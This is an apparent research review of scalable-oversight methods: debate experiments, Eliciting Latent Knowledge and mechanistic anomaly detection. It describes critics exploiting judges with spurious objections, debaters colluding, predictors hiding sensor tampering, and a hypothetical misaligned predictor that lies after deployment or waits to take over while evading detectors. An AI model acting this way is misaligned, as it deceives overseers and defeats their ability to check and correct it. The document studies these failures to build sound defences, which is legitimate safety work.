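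Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, using a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the exploitation grew worse during training. They suspect that the problems were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). Easy problems may explain part of the exploitation, but the critic in Kenton and colleagues' own experiment also became dominant until they restricted it.

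A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose a harsh critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything, so that it accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. Right answers still receive five times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training continues to favour them. A judge that is too harsh can therefore still train a solver, as long as it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. But its individual verdicts would be of little use for telling whether a particular answer was right.

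### When a critique improves the verdict

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied those individual verdicts without training any models. A stronger model solved a problem, a second copy of it chose whether to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were programming tasks and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later paper by Elasky and colleagues, added maths.

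They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. A perfect score is 1. In the table, "defence" means the solver also argued for its own solution.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
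| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
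| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight, but they compare judges that saw a full debate with judges that saw a solution and the solver's defence of it. In maths, the defence made all three judges worse, so that baseline was easier to beat. A critique clearly helped in four cases when the comparison was with a judge that saw only the solution, which is the usual arrangement in training. In the gpt-oss maths case, the critique mostly undid the harm from the defence.

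Where critiques helped on code and puzzles, they mainly led the judge to approve fewer wrong answers. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. Further rounds of argument after the first critique changed almost nothing.

Two conditions separated successes from failures in the original five pairings. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge failed on the second condition. Among its correct verdicts on code, it did its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic and in only 16–31% with one. In the remaining cases with a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions were always met or failed together, so it is unclear from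 these results whether one alone would be enough.

Even the successful judges may not have checked much. On the original tasks, their scores ended within three percentage points of the critic's. In the later analysis, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder problems, where critics make more mistakes, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were largely rubber-stamping the critic.

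A judge that simply follows the critic does little harm if the critic is free to agree with the solver and has no reason to mislead. In the training that Kenton and colleagues used, the critic is rewarded for every rejection, so such a judge would reject everything and the solver would learn nothing. A reader of the later post objected that a critic free to agree is just part of a better grading procedure, and that the adversarial version is the one that matters for oversight. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their critic was not adversarial and said they plan to train both kinds.

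Kenton and colleagues also have evidence that a critic can't easily pass its knowledge to the judge. They trained a critic on fixed solutions, with the true answers available. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely in response to critiques. In either case, a more capable critic won't help much unless developers also improve how the judge uses critiques.

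### Does the critic have to train too?

Kenton and colleagues think debate works because the solver and critic push each other to improve, since a frozen critic did no better than no critic in preliminary experiments. If they are right, developers have to train both. Allowing draws did not help, and neither did two methods without a critic. When the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, the solver exploited it faster because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly.

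Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result in 2026 using a substitute for training that takes less compute. A model wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in coding, formal proof and visual puzzles, and 50 critiques of each solution. The group imitated a trained solver by selecting solutions that the judge scored highly, and a trained critic by selecting the critiques that lowered the score most. On coding problems, selecting high-scoring solutions without using critiques reduced accuracy. Adding an unselected critique removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of problem.

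If that result holds in real training, much of debate's benefit would come from showing the judge an objection, and developers could avoid training a critic that learns to bluff. But selecting the best of ten or twenty answers applies much less pressure than a long training run. Selection also treats each problem separately, so the solver can't learn a habit that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. A frozen critic might fail against that kind of habit. Arcadia Alignment treats the question as open because its method is too noisy to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

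### People as judges

Human judges face an extra difficulty because people tend to favour information that supports what they already believe. Recchia and colleagues tested how this confirmation bias affects oversight. In their first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from a chatbot whose first answers were right 75% of the time. The participants knew it was usually but not always right. Their final answers were 71% accurate, slightly worse than if they had always accepted the chatbot's first answer.

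Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers, which is close to a one-round debate. They were no more accurate overall, but they did better on questions that the chatbot got wrong, which matter most for oversight. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison on those questions in advance.

In the second study, 106 people saw a model's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched the topic online for about 20 minutes. They became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and even when they earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Research questions that the model wrote to help people check its work did not improve the results. Ten people who never saw the model's answers were 73% accurate, about the same as those who did.

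Recchia and colleagues suggest that a judge should ideally not know which answer the model favours. A debate between solver and critic can't meet that condition, because the judge has to evaluate the solver's answer. If people already trust the model, the critic has to overcome that trust as well as explain the error.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known topics in science and technology. They arranged the groups so that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. Taking a majority vote among several readers raised accuracy to 62.5%, and weighting the votes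 by confidence raised it to 65.3%.

These are real improvements, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Readers who were very confident after the debate were right about 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of readers. A developer who used only their verdicts for training would have no reward for most answers.

The effect of debate varied a lot between AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to hold false beliefs about the topics, reading debates made Claude slightly less accurate but raised Gemini's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%.

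Carro and colleagues conclude that debate looks more promising for human judges than for weak AI ones. Their results are evidence against the idea that any judge will benefit from a debate, but weaker evidence about debate as a training method, since nobody trained the debaters. Kenton and colleagues also found only a small gain in peak accuracy. Most of debate's advantage in their experiment appeared later in training, as the judge without a critic got worse.

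### Tasks without an answer key

All the experiments that trained or selected solvers used problems with checkable answers. Debate would be most useful for tasks where nobody can check the answer, such as open-ended research, but it may work less well there. A critic can show in one line that a sum is wrong, but if the objection is that a research plan rests on a doubtful assumption, the judge may have no way to tell whether it is serious or only sounds convincing.

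The maths experiment may have been unusually hard for the judge, though, because the judge was told to decide only whether the final answer was correct. A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right answer, so even after the critic had exposed a real flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem to reach a verdict. If the task is instead to produce sound reasoning, one confirmed flaw can be enough to reject the work. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing debate on less clear-cut tasks by training small models with a small judge and using a much stronger judge's verdicts in place of known correct answers.

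Debate also assumes that both sides try to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. For example, the critic might ignore a flaw that serves a goal both sides share. When one model plays both roles, the two sides would share such a goal from the start. Training discourages collusion, since a critic gets more reward for exposing the flaw than for staying silent. But the algorithm can reinforce only critiques that the model actually writes, so a critic that never mentioned the flaw would never receive that reward. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude.

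## Supervising with a predictor and checking its internal reasons

A debate judge sees only the arguments the two sides present, so a flaw that neither side mentions will probably go unnoticed. A predictor is another way to supervise plans that people can't follow, because people only have to judge its forecast and not the plan.

### A diamond in a vault

The example of the diamond in the vault comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The vault's owner can watch the diamond on camera but can't operate the complicated machinery that protects it. An AI system runs the machinery in three steps:

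1. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show.
2. People rate some of these forecasts, and another model learns to predict their ratings.
3. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose forecast gets the best predicted rating.

The predictor can learn from recorded footage, which needs no human labels, so it may model the vault far better than its owner does. But the search selects plans by how good the predicted footage looks. A plan that fakes the footage can get the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe, and the search may well find the fake first if faking is easier than stopping a thief.

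Wang's judges failed because they accepted wrong answers. In the vault example, a plan can be a disaster even if the predictor is perfectly accurate, because the camera can show a diamond after the real one is gone. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own security system.

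### Why a forecast can look safe when the diamond is gone

The predictor may be too weak to foresee the tampering. Suppose a much stronger policy writes the plan, and one step exploits a flaw in the camera's memory that the predictor doesn't model. The predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because, in its model of events, the diamond never moves. The forecast turns out to be right because the policy fakes footage that shows a diamond. Nothing inside the predictor represents the theft, so no method of reading its internals can reveal it. Only a better predictor or a different safeguard would help. The problem is most serious when a separate policy writes the plans. By contrast, a search that relies on the predictor's forecasts can't favour tampering that the predictor doesn't foresee, though it might still choose such a plan by accident.

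A more capable predictor may foresee the tampering but produce images that don't show it. To forecast what a hacked camera will display, the predictor generally has to represent the hack somewhere in its computation, but the people rating the forecast see only the images. Reading the predictor's internals could help a great deal here, and research on eliciting latent knowledge tries to solve this case.

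Finally, a misaligned predictor might forecast safe-looking footage on purpose, so that people approve a plan that serves its own goal.

In every case, people see the same safe diamond in the forecast. Developers therefore need some reason to think that the predictor understands the plans it evaluates before they rely on a method that reads its internals.

### Training a reporter

To extract the predictor's knowledge, developers could train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't provide correct answers for plans they don't understand, so developers would train the reporter on easy cases where any tampering is obvious, such as when a weak AI runs the vault. They would then hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

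At least two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* instead works out what a person watching the forecast footage would believe.

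| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and hacks the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

The easy cases cover only the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so the developers can't tell from the training data which one they have. Any mistakes in the labels make training favour the human simulator, because it matches people's wrong answers and the direct translator doesn't. Burns and colleagues had the same worry about strong students that learn to predict their teacher.

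Harder training data would help only up to a point. One person could tamper with the vault in a way that fools other people, and then label the case correctly. Such cases would catch a reporter that simulates a casual viewer, but not one that simulates a very thorough person who checks every trick people could think of. That reporter would miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that nobody understands. Debate and similar methods might extend what people understand, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that even if they worked perfectly, the predictor could learn things that human-style research would take far more computing power to discover.

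Developers could also favour translators through the reporter's design, by penalising a reporter for relying on later stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor presumably works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show. The penalty could fail if a thief rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief takes it, so a reporter under pressure to answer early could say "safe" before the theft is decided.

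In early 2022, a contest for better ideas drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to each of the main families of proposals, which together covered about 90% of entries. One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some other task, since true answers should be useful. But a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. If developers prevented that, it could encode the information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

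These cases are possible, but nobody showed that they happen. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can imagine any predictor for which it would fail, however unlikely, because they want methods that keep working as models become much more capable. Their counterexamples show that no known training method guarantees a direct translator, but not that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. For practical use, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests training many reporters in different ways and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. This works if at least one reporter is a direct translator and training doesn't reward any of them for reporting tampering.

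The original problem also makes a generous assumption about the predictor. For most of the report, Christiano and colleagues imagine one that calculates what is likely to happen and forecasts as well as it can, but uses concepts unlike ours, so the difficulty is translating them. They use an appendix to discuss predictors that contain their own optimisation process, which might pursue a goal other than accuracy. They couldn't say whether translation was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, and were pessimistic about the harder cases without more research. A reporter that is reliable when the predictor aims only for accuracy might therefore fail when it has another goal.

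### Checking the reasons behind a forecast

Christiano's next proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), would let developers check the predictor's reasons without having to put its knowledge into words. They would explain why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in ordinary cases. When a new plan led to the same forecast, they would check whether that explanation still applied.

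Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual measurements. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu gave the example of a factory that can't define a bad widget but knows that most of its widgets are good. It could measure every widget and reject those far from the average. This method won't catch a good fake, because a faked forecast looks exactly like a normal one. *Mechanistic* anomaly detection checks the computation that produced the forecast, so the result depends on whether the predictor handles a plan in the usual way, not on how strange the plan looks.

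Suppose the predictor simulates light. The diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because its atoms stay in place and reflect light in the same way. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but now because the thief built the fake to match. Christiano expects tampering to differ quite generally from normal operation in this way. A hacked camera could show almost anything, so something must have made it show exactly the right picture.

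The explanation has to be about how the predictor's weights and inputs produce its forecasts. Saying that the predictor forecasts a diamond because developers trained it to match real footage is true but useless here, because it applies equally to footage from a hacked camera.

In the simplest version, the predictor has N separate reasons for forecasting a safe-looking diamond, and reason k accounts for a probability pₖ. The algorithm is:

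1. Collect a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears safe and, as far as the developers can tell, really is.
2. Explain the predictor's safe-looking forecasts on this set as a collection of reasons.
3. Choose a small number ε (epsilon) that is larger than the total probability of bad reasons, such as tampering, in the trusted set.
4. Keep every sub-explanation, meaning every selection S of these reasons, that covers at least 1 − ε of the behaviour:

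   sum of pₖ over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

5. For a new plan with a safe-looking forecast, check every sub-explanation from step 4. If any of them fails to explain the forecast, flag the plan.

The developers don't need to know which reasons are bad. If the bad reasons add up to less than ε, the good reasons cover more than 1 − ε, so the selections the algorithm keeps include the one with exactly the good reasons. That selection can't explain a forecast that looks safe only because of tampering, so the algorithm flags the forecast. When several reasons contribute to one forecast, the algorithm uses the lowest share of the effect that any kept selection explains.

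This argument works only if reasons are general parts of the computation, like terms in a sum. If a sub-explanation could leave out individual cases, it could be "the lock holds, except tonight at 2:14". That exception barely reduces coverage, so for any forecast the algorithm could find a selection that fails to explain it, and it would flag every forecast.

Nobody knows how to carry out step 2 for a large neural network. In 2022 Christiano had two candidates for a definition of an explanation, a theory of informal mathematical arguments that later evidence can overturn and a Redwood Research method called causal scrubbing, but no adequate definition. The Alignment Research Center's later *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plans, mostly set aside for now, and says that nobody has yet turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical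 conjecture. The algorithm is best read as a precise account of what good explanations would make possible. Researchers who test detectors on real models use simpler substitutes for explanations.

### A worked example

Suppose the forecasts in a trusted set look safe for three different reasons. In 60% of cases nobody comes near the vault, in 39.9% someone tries the door and the lock holds, and in 0.1% the developers don't understand the reason. They set ε to 0.002, so a sub-explanation must cover at least 99.8% of the behaviour.

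| Reasons included | Share covered | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody came, lock held, third reason | 1.000 | Yes |
| Nobody came, lock held | 0.999 | Yes |
| Nobody came, third reason | 0.601 | No |
| Lock held, third reason | 0.400 | No |
| Any one reason alone | 0.600 at most | No |

The algorithm keeps two sub-explanations. If the diamond appears safe under a new plan because the lock holds, both explain the forecast and the plan passes. If it appears safe for the third reason, the sub-explanation without that reason doesn't explain the forecast, and the algorithm flags the plan. Neither sub-explanation explains a forecast whose reason never occurred in the trusted set.

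The third reason might be a hacked camera that slipped into the trusted set, or a guard who takes the diamond out for cleaning and puts it back. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the algorithm would flag either one.

Lowering ε to 0.0005 would stop the false alarm. A sub-explanation would then have to cover 0.9995, so only the full set of reasons would qualify, and the third reason would always pass. But if the third reason is a hacked camera, the algorithm would now miss it. The lower setting is safe only if the developers have good evidence that tampering makes up less than 0.05% of the trusted set. If they checked 6,000 randomly chosen cases and found no tampering, they could be about 95% confident of that, provided their checks never miss tampering. For an ε of 0.002, 1,500 cases would be enough.

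Many rare reasons are harder to handle than one. Christiano considers a predictor with a billion equally common reasons for a safe-looking forecast and an ε of one in a billion. Any one reason can be left out while keeping enough coverage, so the algorithm can't distinguish that reason from tampering. This is true of all billion reasons, so the algorithm would flag every normal forecast. Christiano calls this kind of failure mild and manageable, because developers could lower ε or have the AI propose a range of plans with the usual mix of reasons. Leaving out any one reason would then still explain nearly all of the range. But lowering ε requires a cleaner trusted set, and one in a billion is already far beyond what people could check by hand.

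Xu gave Filan a more optimistic estimate for new inputs that come from the same source as the trusted set. Suppose the detector flags any reason that never appeared among a million trusted examples. A reason much more common than one in a million would almost certainly have appeared, so Xu expects a false alarm rate of roughly one in a million. Developers could lower it by collecting more examples. The estimate holds only if the predictor uses fairly few, broad reasons. With a billion equally common reasons, a million examples would cover at most 0.1% of them, so nearly every new input would raise a false alarm.

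### When a good plan is new

False alarms become much more serious when the situation changes. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault while the developers were collecting the trusted set. Then a robber arrives with a new kind of drill, and the AI finds a way to stop the drill and keep the diamond safe. This defence never appeared in the trusted set, so the algorithm flags it just as it would flag a hacked camera, and the owner can't use the best plan when it is most needed.

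Filan pressed Xu on this with the example of an AI journalist that has to cover a sudden coup. Xu replied that a new event doesn't have to mean a new mechanism. A model that has learned to add can use the same procedure on larger numbers than it has seen, and the journalist can report on a coup as usual, by describing what the cameras show. Inventing stories instead would be a new mechanism. Filan then asked about someone learning chess, who has to think about new things such as tempo and position. At a high enough level of abstraction, this is the same kind of reasoning as before, but such a broad description might also cover behaviour that the detector is supposed to catch.

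The vault has the same difficulty. Describing the usual reason as "this lock held" is too narrow, because any new defence would then count as an anomaly. "The AI found actions that led to good footage" is too broad, because it covers a hacked camera as well as a new defence. A useful detector needs a description in between, such as "the AI kept the diamond in place". The algorithm has no rule for finding that description, and people can't write it down because they don't know how the predictor represents the diamond.

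Christiano points out that a limited detector would still be useful, because an AI that had to keep the diamond safe for familiar reasons could use the locks and doors in ways too complicated for any person to plan. In some other uses, people could examine each flagged case and tell whether it is bad, which the vault's owner can't do.

### Comparing two sensors

Christiano thinks the problem can't be fixed with only one sensor, because nothing distinguishes "the diamond is safe" from all the other events that lead to a normal reading. A second sensor might help. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate and is also on camera. Whether nobody comes or a clever defence stops a robber, the diamond is safe, and this makes both readings normal. The two sequences of events begin differently, but both pass through the diamond's safety. A robber who tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading,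 and those events never pass through the diamond's safety.

The detector would therefore check why the sensors agree. As before, a sub-explanation must cover at least 1 − ε of the behaviour in the trusted set, but that behaviour is now the agreement between the sensors. The sub-explanation must also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the detector finds the one that explains the least of the agreement on the new input. If that sub-explanation leaves the agreement unexplained, the detector flags the plan.

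A clever defence should now pass. A sub-explanation has to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety in order to explain the camera's reading. It also has to include the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement, which explains the trusted set. Together, these links explain why the sensors agree under the new plan.

A plan that tampers should still fail the check. A sub-explanation can include the links from tampering to the camera and to the plate, which explain each reading. But it can leave out tampering as a cause of the agreement between the readings, because tampering accounts for almost none of that agreement in the trusted set. The agreement on the new input is then unexplained.

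The remedy traces the two readings back to a shared cause, which may not be the thing the owner cares about. Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake of the same look and weight. The swap might pass because both sensors still respond to an object with that look and weight. The original algorithm would probably have caught it, because a swap is a new reason for the diamond to look the same. The two-sensor version may miss new kinds of theft because it is built to accept new ways of keeping the diamond safe.

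Christiano proposed a small grid world for testing detectors. A robot first moves around pushing objects, then a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A good plan for the robot traps the robber, while a bad one hides the theft from the sensors by putting diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight on the pressure plate. This tampering should be easier to catch if different objects produce the two readings than if a single convincing fake produces both. A real vault would therefore need sensors that respond to something only the real diamond has. Christiano had mostly set this remedy aside until it was clearer what explanations would look like.

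### Can different reasons always be told apart?

Even a perfect definition of a reason would be of little use without a practical way to tell which reason was at work. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for cases where there may be no such way, and the closest one it finds is in number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random smaller number a and passes n if aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a. For example, 15 fails with a = 2, because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8. But a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its prime factors, all divide 560.

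In this analogy, passing the test corresponds to a forecast that looks safe, a prime to a diamond that is safe, and a Carmichael number to a hacked camera. Suppose we search for a number that passes the test and also has some property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. The search may well return a Carmichael number, and nothing in the test's arithmetic would distinguish it from a prime. A predictor that worked like this could forecast the footage correctly without representing whether the diamond was there. The usual argument that an accurate predictor must represent the tampering would then fail.

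The example isn't a complete counterexample, because better tests exist. The Miller–Rabin test also checks smaller powers. With a = 2, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the second remainder could only be 1 or 560, so the 67 shows that 561 is not prime. Christiano knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms give the same result and no known efficient method can tell them apart.

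Even so, Christiano gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The claim would have to hold for every kind of computation, and counterexamples are hard to look for without a definition of "different mechanisms". Even if a good method exists, people may not find it. They knew the Fermat test long before they had an efficient test without its blind spot, and training could likewise find a good predictor but no way to detect tampering.

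If there are kinds of tampering that no efficient method can distinguish from normal operation, other approaches would fail as well. No reward could train a reporter to make the distinction, and researchers who studied the predictor's internals couldn't make it either. Debate would have the same problem if the best plans depended on such a predictor.

Developers would then need another way to prevent or detect tampering. They could, perhaps with help from other AI systems, make the sensors so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier. Or they could make accidental tampering practically impossible and look for signs of deliberate tampering in the system that proposes the plans, even if the predictor contains none. Christiano finds the first option plausible but frightening, because only the strength of the sensors would stop the most capable systems from tampering. Repeated improvements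 to the sensors could also make the vault seem to work well for years, until a plan fooled the sensors despite them.

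## Does anomaly detection still work if the predictor is misaligned?

A misaligned predictor can fool people even if nobody tampers with the sensors. If lying serves its goal, it can forecast a safe diamond when it expects the camera to show an empty pedestal. Christiano thinks mechanistic anomaly detection could catch both this lie and sensor tampering. The main objection is that such a predictor may lie for the same reason it previously told the truth, so the lie may not register as an anomaly.

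### The paperclip predictor

In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal, Christiano imagines that developers train a network to predict videos, but the network they get has the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips. During training, the network concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so it reports what it believes. After deployment, it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion that will make more paperclips.

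The honest and dishonest answers come from the same parts of the network, but Christiano hopes they have different explanations. In training, the answers vary from one video to the next because the network's beliefs vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. In deployment, they vary with what the network is trying to make people believe. A detector that has captured the pattern in training should flag the different pattern in deployment.

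Anomaly detection might also catch a predictor that isn't trying to deceive anyone but suspects it is in a simulation. Such a predictor forecasts normally until some crucial moment, when it expects whoever runs the simulation to interfere, and then its forecasts go badly wrong. Christiano would treat this as the same kind of anomaly, because something that never affected the forecasts in training now determines them.

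### The same goal throughout

The main objection, which Filan raised in the interview with Mark Xu, is that a scheming AI, described abstractly enough, does the same thing all along, because it is ["always just waiting until you can take over"]. The paperclip predictor tells the truth in training and lies later for the same reason, to get the most paperclips. Anomaly detection would not flag the lie if it counts "this forecast serves my goal" as the predictor's normal reason.

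The objection gets stronger if developers make the detector more tolerant of new situations. Xu gives the example of a meteor heading for Earth. People would want an AI to do whatever it takes to deflect the meteor, even if it never did anything similar in training. A detector could allow this because the AI is pursuing its usual goal in new circumstances. But for the same reason, it would also have to allow a rebellion by an AI that sees the meteor as a useful distraction.

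Anomaly detection can still work if the explanation of the AI's good behaviour is narrow enough. Filan described an AI that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, so it checks every day whether day 50 has come. Suppose its training ends on day 40. Xu replied that any good explanation of its behaviour in training must include the fact that the check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation no longer applies, so the detector can raise an alarm without predicting what the AI will do next.

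Developers don't have to decide which description is right, because the algorithm flags a forecast if any sub-explanation that covers the trusted set fails to explain it. Christiano made this point to Ramana Kumar, who had worried in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's proposal that one explanation might fit both safe and unsafe cases. The algorithm still flags the new case if another explanation covers the trusted set but not that case. The objection holds only if no such narrow sub-explanation exists, or if using it would raise too many false alarms.

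### Replacing the decision with a constant

Vikrant Varma, another commenter, suggested one reason the narrow sub-explanation might not exist. Deceptive reasoning could already shape the predictor's outputs in training, for instance because its training data included text about anomaly detection. Any good explanation of those outputs would then have to include the deceptive reasoning, and the detector might treat it as normal.

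Christiano's reply runs as follows:

1. The predictor asks itself whether to tell the truth or betray its developers. In training, it always decides to tell the truth.
2. A good explanation of its forecasts has to include this decision, or it won't match what the predictor does.
3. Because the decision never varies in training, a sub-explanation can replace it with the constant "tell the truth" and still get every forecast right.
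4. This sub-explanation covers the trusted set, so the algorithm keeps it.
5. On a new input, the predictor decides to lie. The sub-explanation still has "tell the truth" in that place, so it can't explain the forecast, and the algorithm flags it.

A toy formula shows why this works. Let the forecast be

f(x) = b(x) + s(x) × l(x)

Here b(x) is the predictor's real probability that a diamond appears on camera, l(x) is how much a lie would add to that probability, and s(x) is a switch that is 0 for honesty and 1 for betrayal. The sub-explanation fixes s(x) at 0, which leaves f′(x) = b(x).

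| | Trusted case | Another trusted case | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real belief, b | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| What a lie would add, l | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Switch, s | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast, f | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Forecast with the switch fixed at 0, f′ | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Left unexplained | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Even if the predictor thinks about lying on every input, the sub-explanation can leave this deliberation out as long as it always reaches the same conclusion, because it then makes no difference to the trusted forecasts. This answers Varma's example well as stated, but it requires the switch to be a separate part of the explanation and to stay at 0 throughout the trusted set.

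### If the predictor never makes a separate decision

A real network might not contain anything like a yes-or-no question about betrayal. It might simply choose whichever forecast serves its goal best. Suppose it chooses the forecast y that maximises

g × y − p × (y − b)²

where g is what it gains from a more reassuring forecast and p is how much it loses by being inaccurate. The best choice is

y = b + g / (2p)

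In training, nobody acts on the forecasts, so g is 0 and the predictor reports its belief. If g rises to 1.8 times p in deployment, the predictor adds 0.90 to its belief, as in the table. The objection is right that the predictor's goal and method of choosing stay the same throughout. But the term g/(2p) is always 0 in training, so a sub-explanation can set it to 0 and then fail to explain the lie. Having one goal throughout is therefore not enough to defeat the detector.

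Anomaly detection can fail if the explanation can't be divided at that point. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), by a former ARC researcher, calls an explanation *teleological* if it relies on an agent's competence and goal. Such explanations are often all we have. For example, we expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. Suppose the whole explanation of a safe-looking diamond is that a very competent AI has the goal of making the camera show one. That explains honest protection and tampering equally well. Any sub-explanation that covers the trusted set would have to include it, so the algorithm would flag nothing.

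The former researcher didn't know where ARC would draw the line. This gets harder if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work, because the explanation then has to cover their goals too. In 2026, an ARC researcher replied that an aligned AI might well fail to align the systems it builds, and that ARC's methods don't guarantee that it will succeed.

### How clean the trusted set has to be

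The switch also has to stay at 0 in nearly all trusted cases. One way to measure coverage is by how much of the variation in forecasts a sub-explanation captures:

share covered = 1 − (average of (f − f′)²) / (variance of f)

Suppose trusted forecasts have a variance of 0.09, so they typically differ from their average by about 0.3. If the predictor lies by adding 0.90 to a fraction q of them, fixing the switch at 0 leaves about q × 0.81/0.09, or 9q, of the variance unexplained. With ε at 0.001, the algorithm keeps this sub-explanation only if the predictor lies in fewer than about one in 9,000 trusted cases. If it lies more often, the explanation of normal behaviour has to include lying, and the detector can miss later lies.

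For lies this large, developers have a good way to clean the set. They can compare each forecast with what the camera later showed. (This would not reveal a hacked camera, but it would reveal a predictor that lied about the footage.)

Small distortions are much harder to find. Suppose the predictor moves every forecast up or down by 0.02, depending on what suits its goal. These shifts account for 0.0004/0.09, or about 0.4%, of the variation, which is more than the 0.1% that a sub-explanation may leave out. If the same term in the explanation produces both these shifts and a later large lie, the algorithm can't find a sub-explanation that omits that term, and the lie may pass as normal. Even if all the shifts went in the same direction, developers would need roughly 2,400 forecasts near 50% to notice a 0.02 bias.

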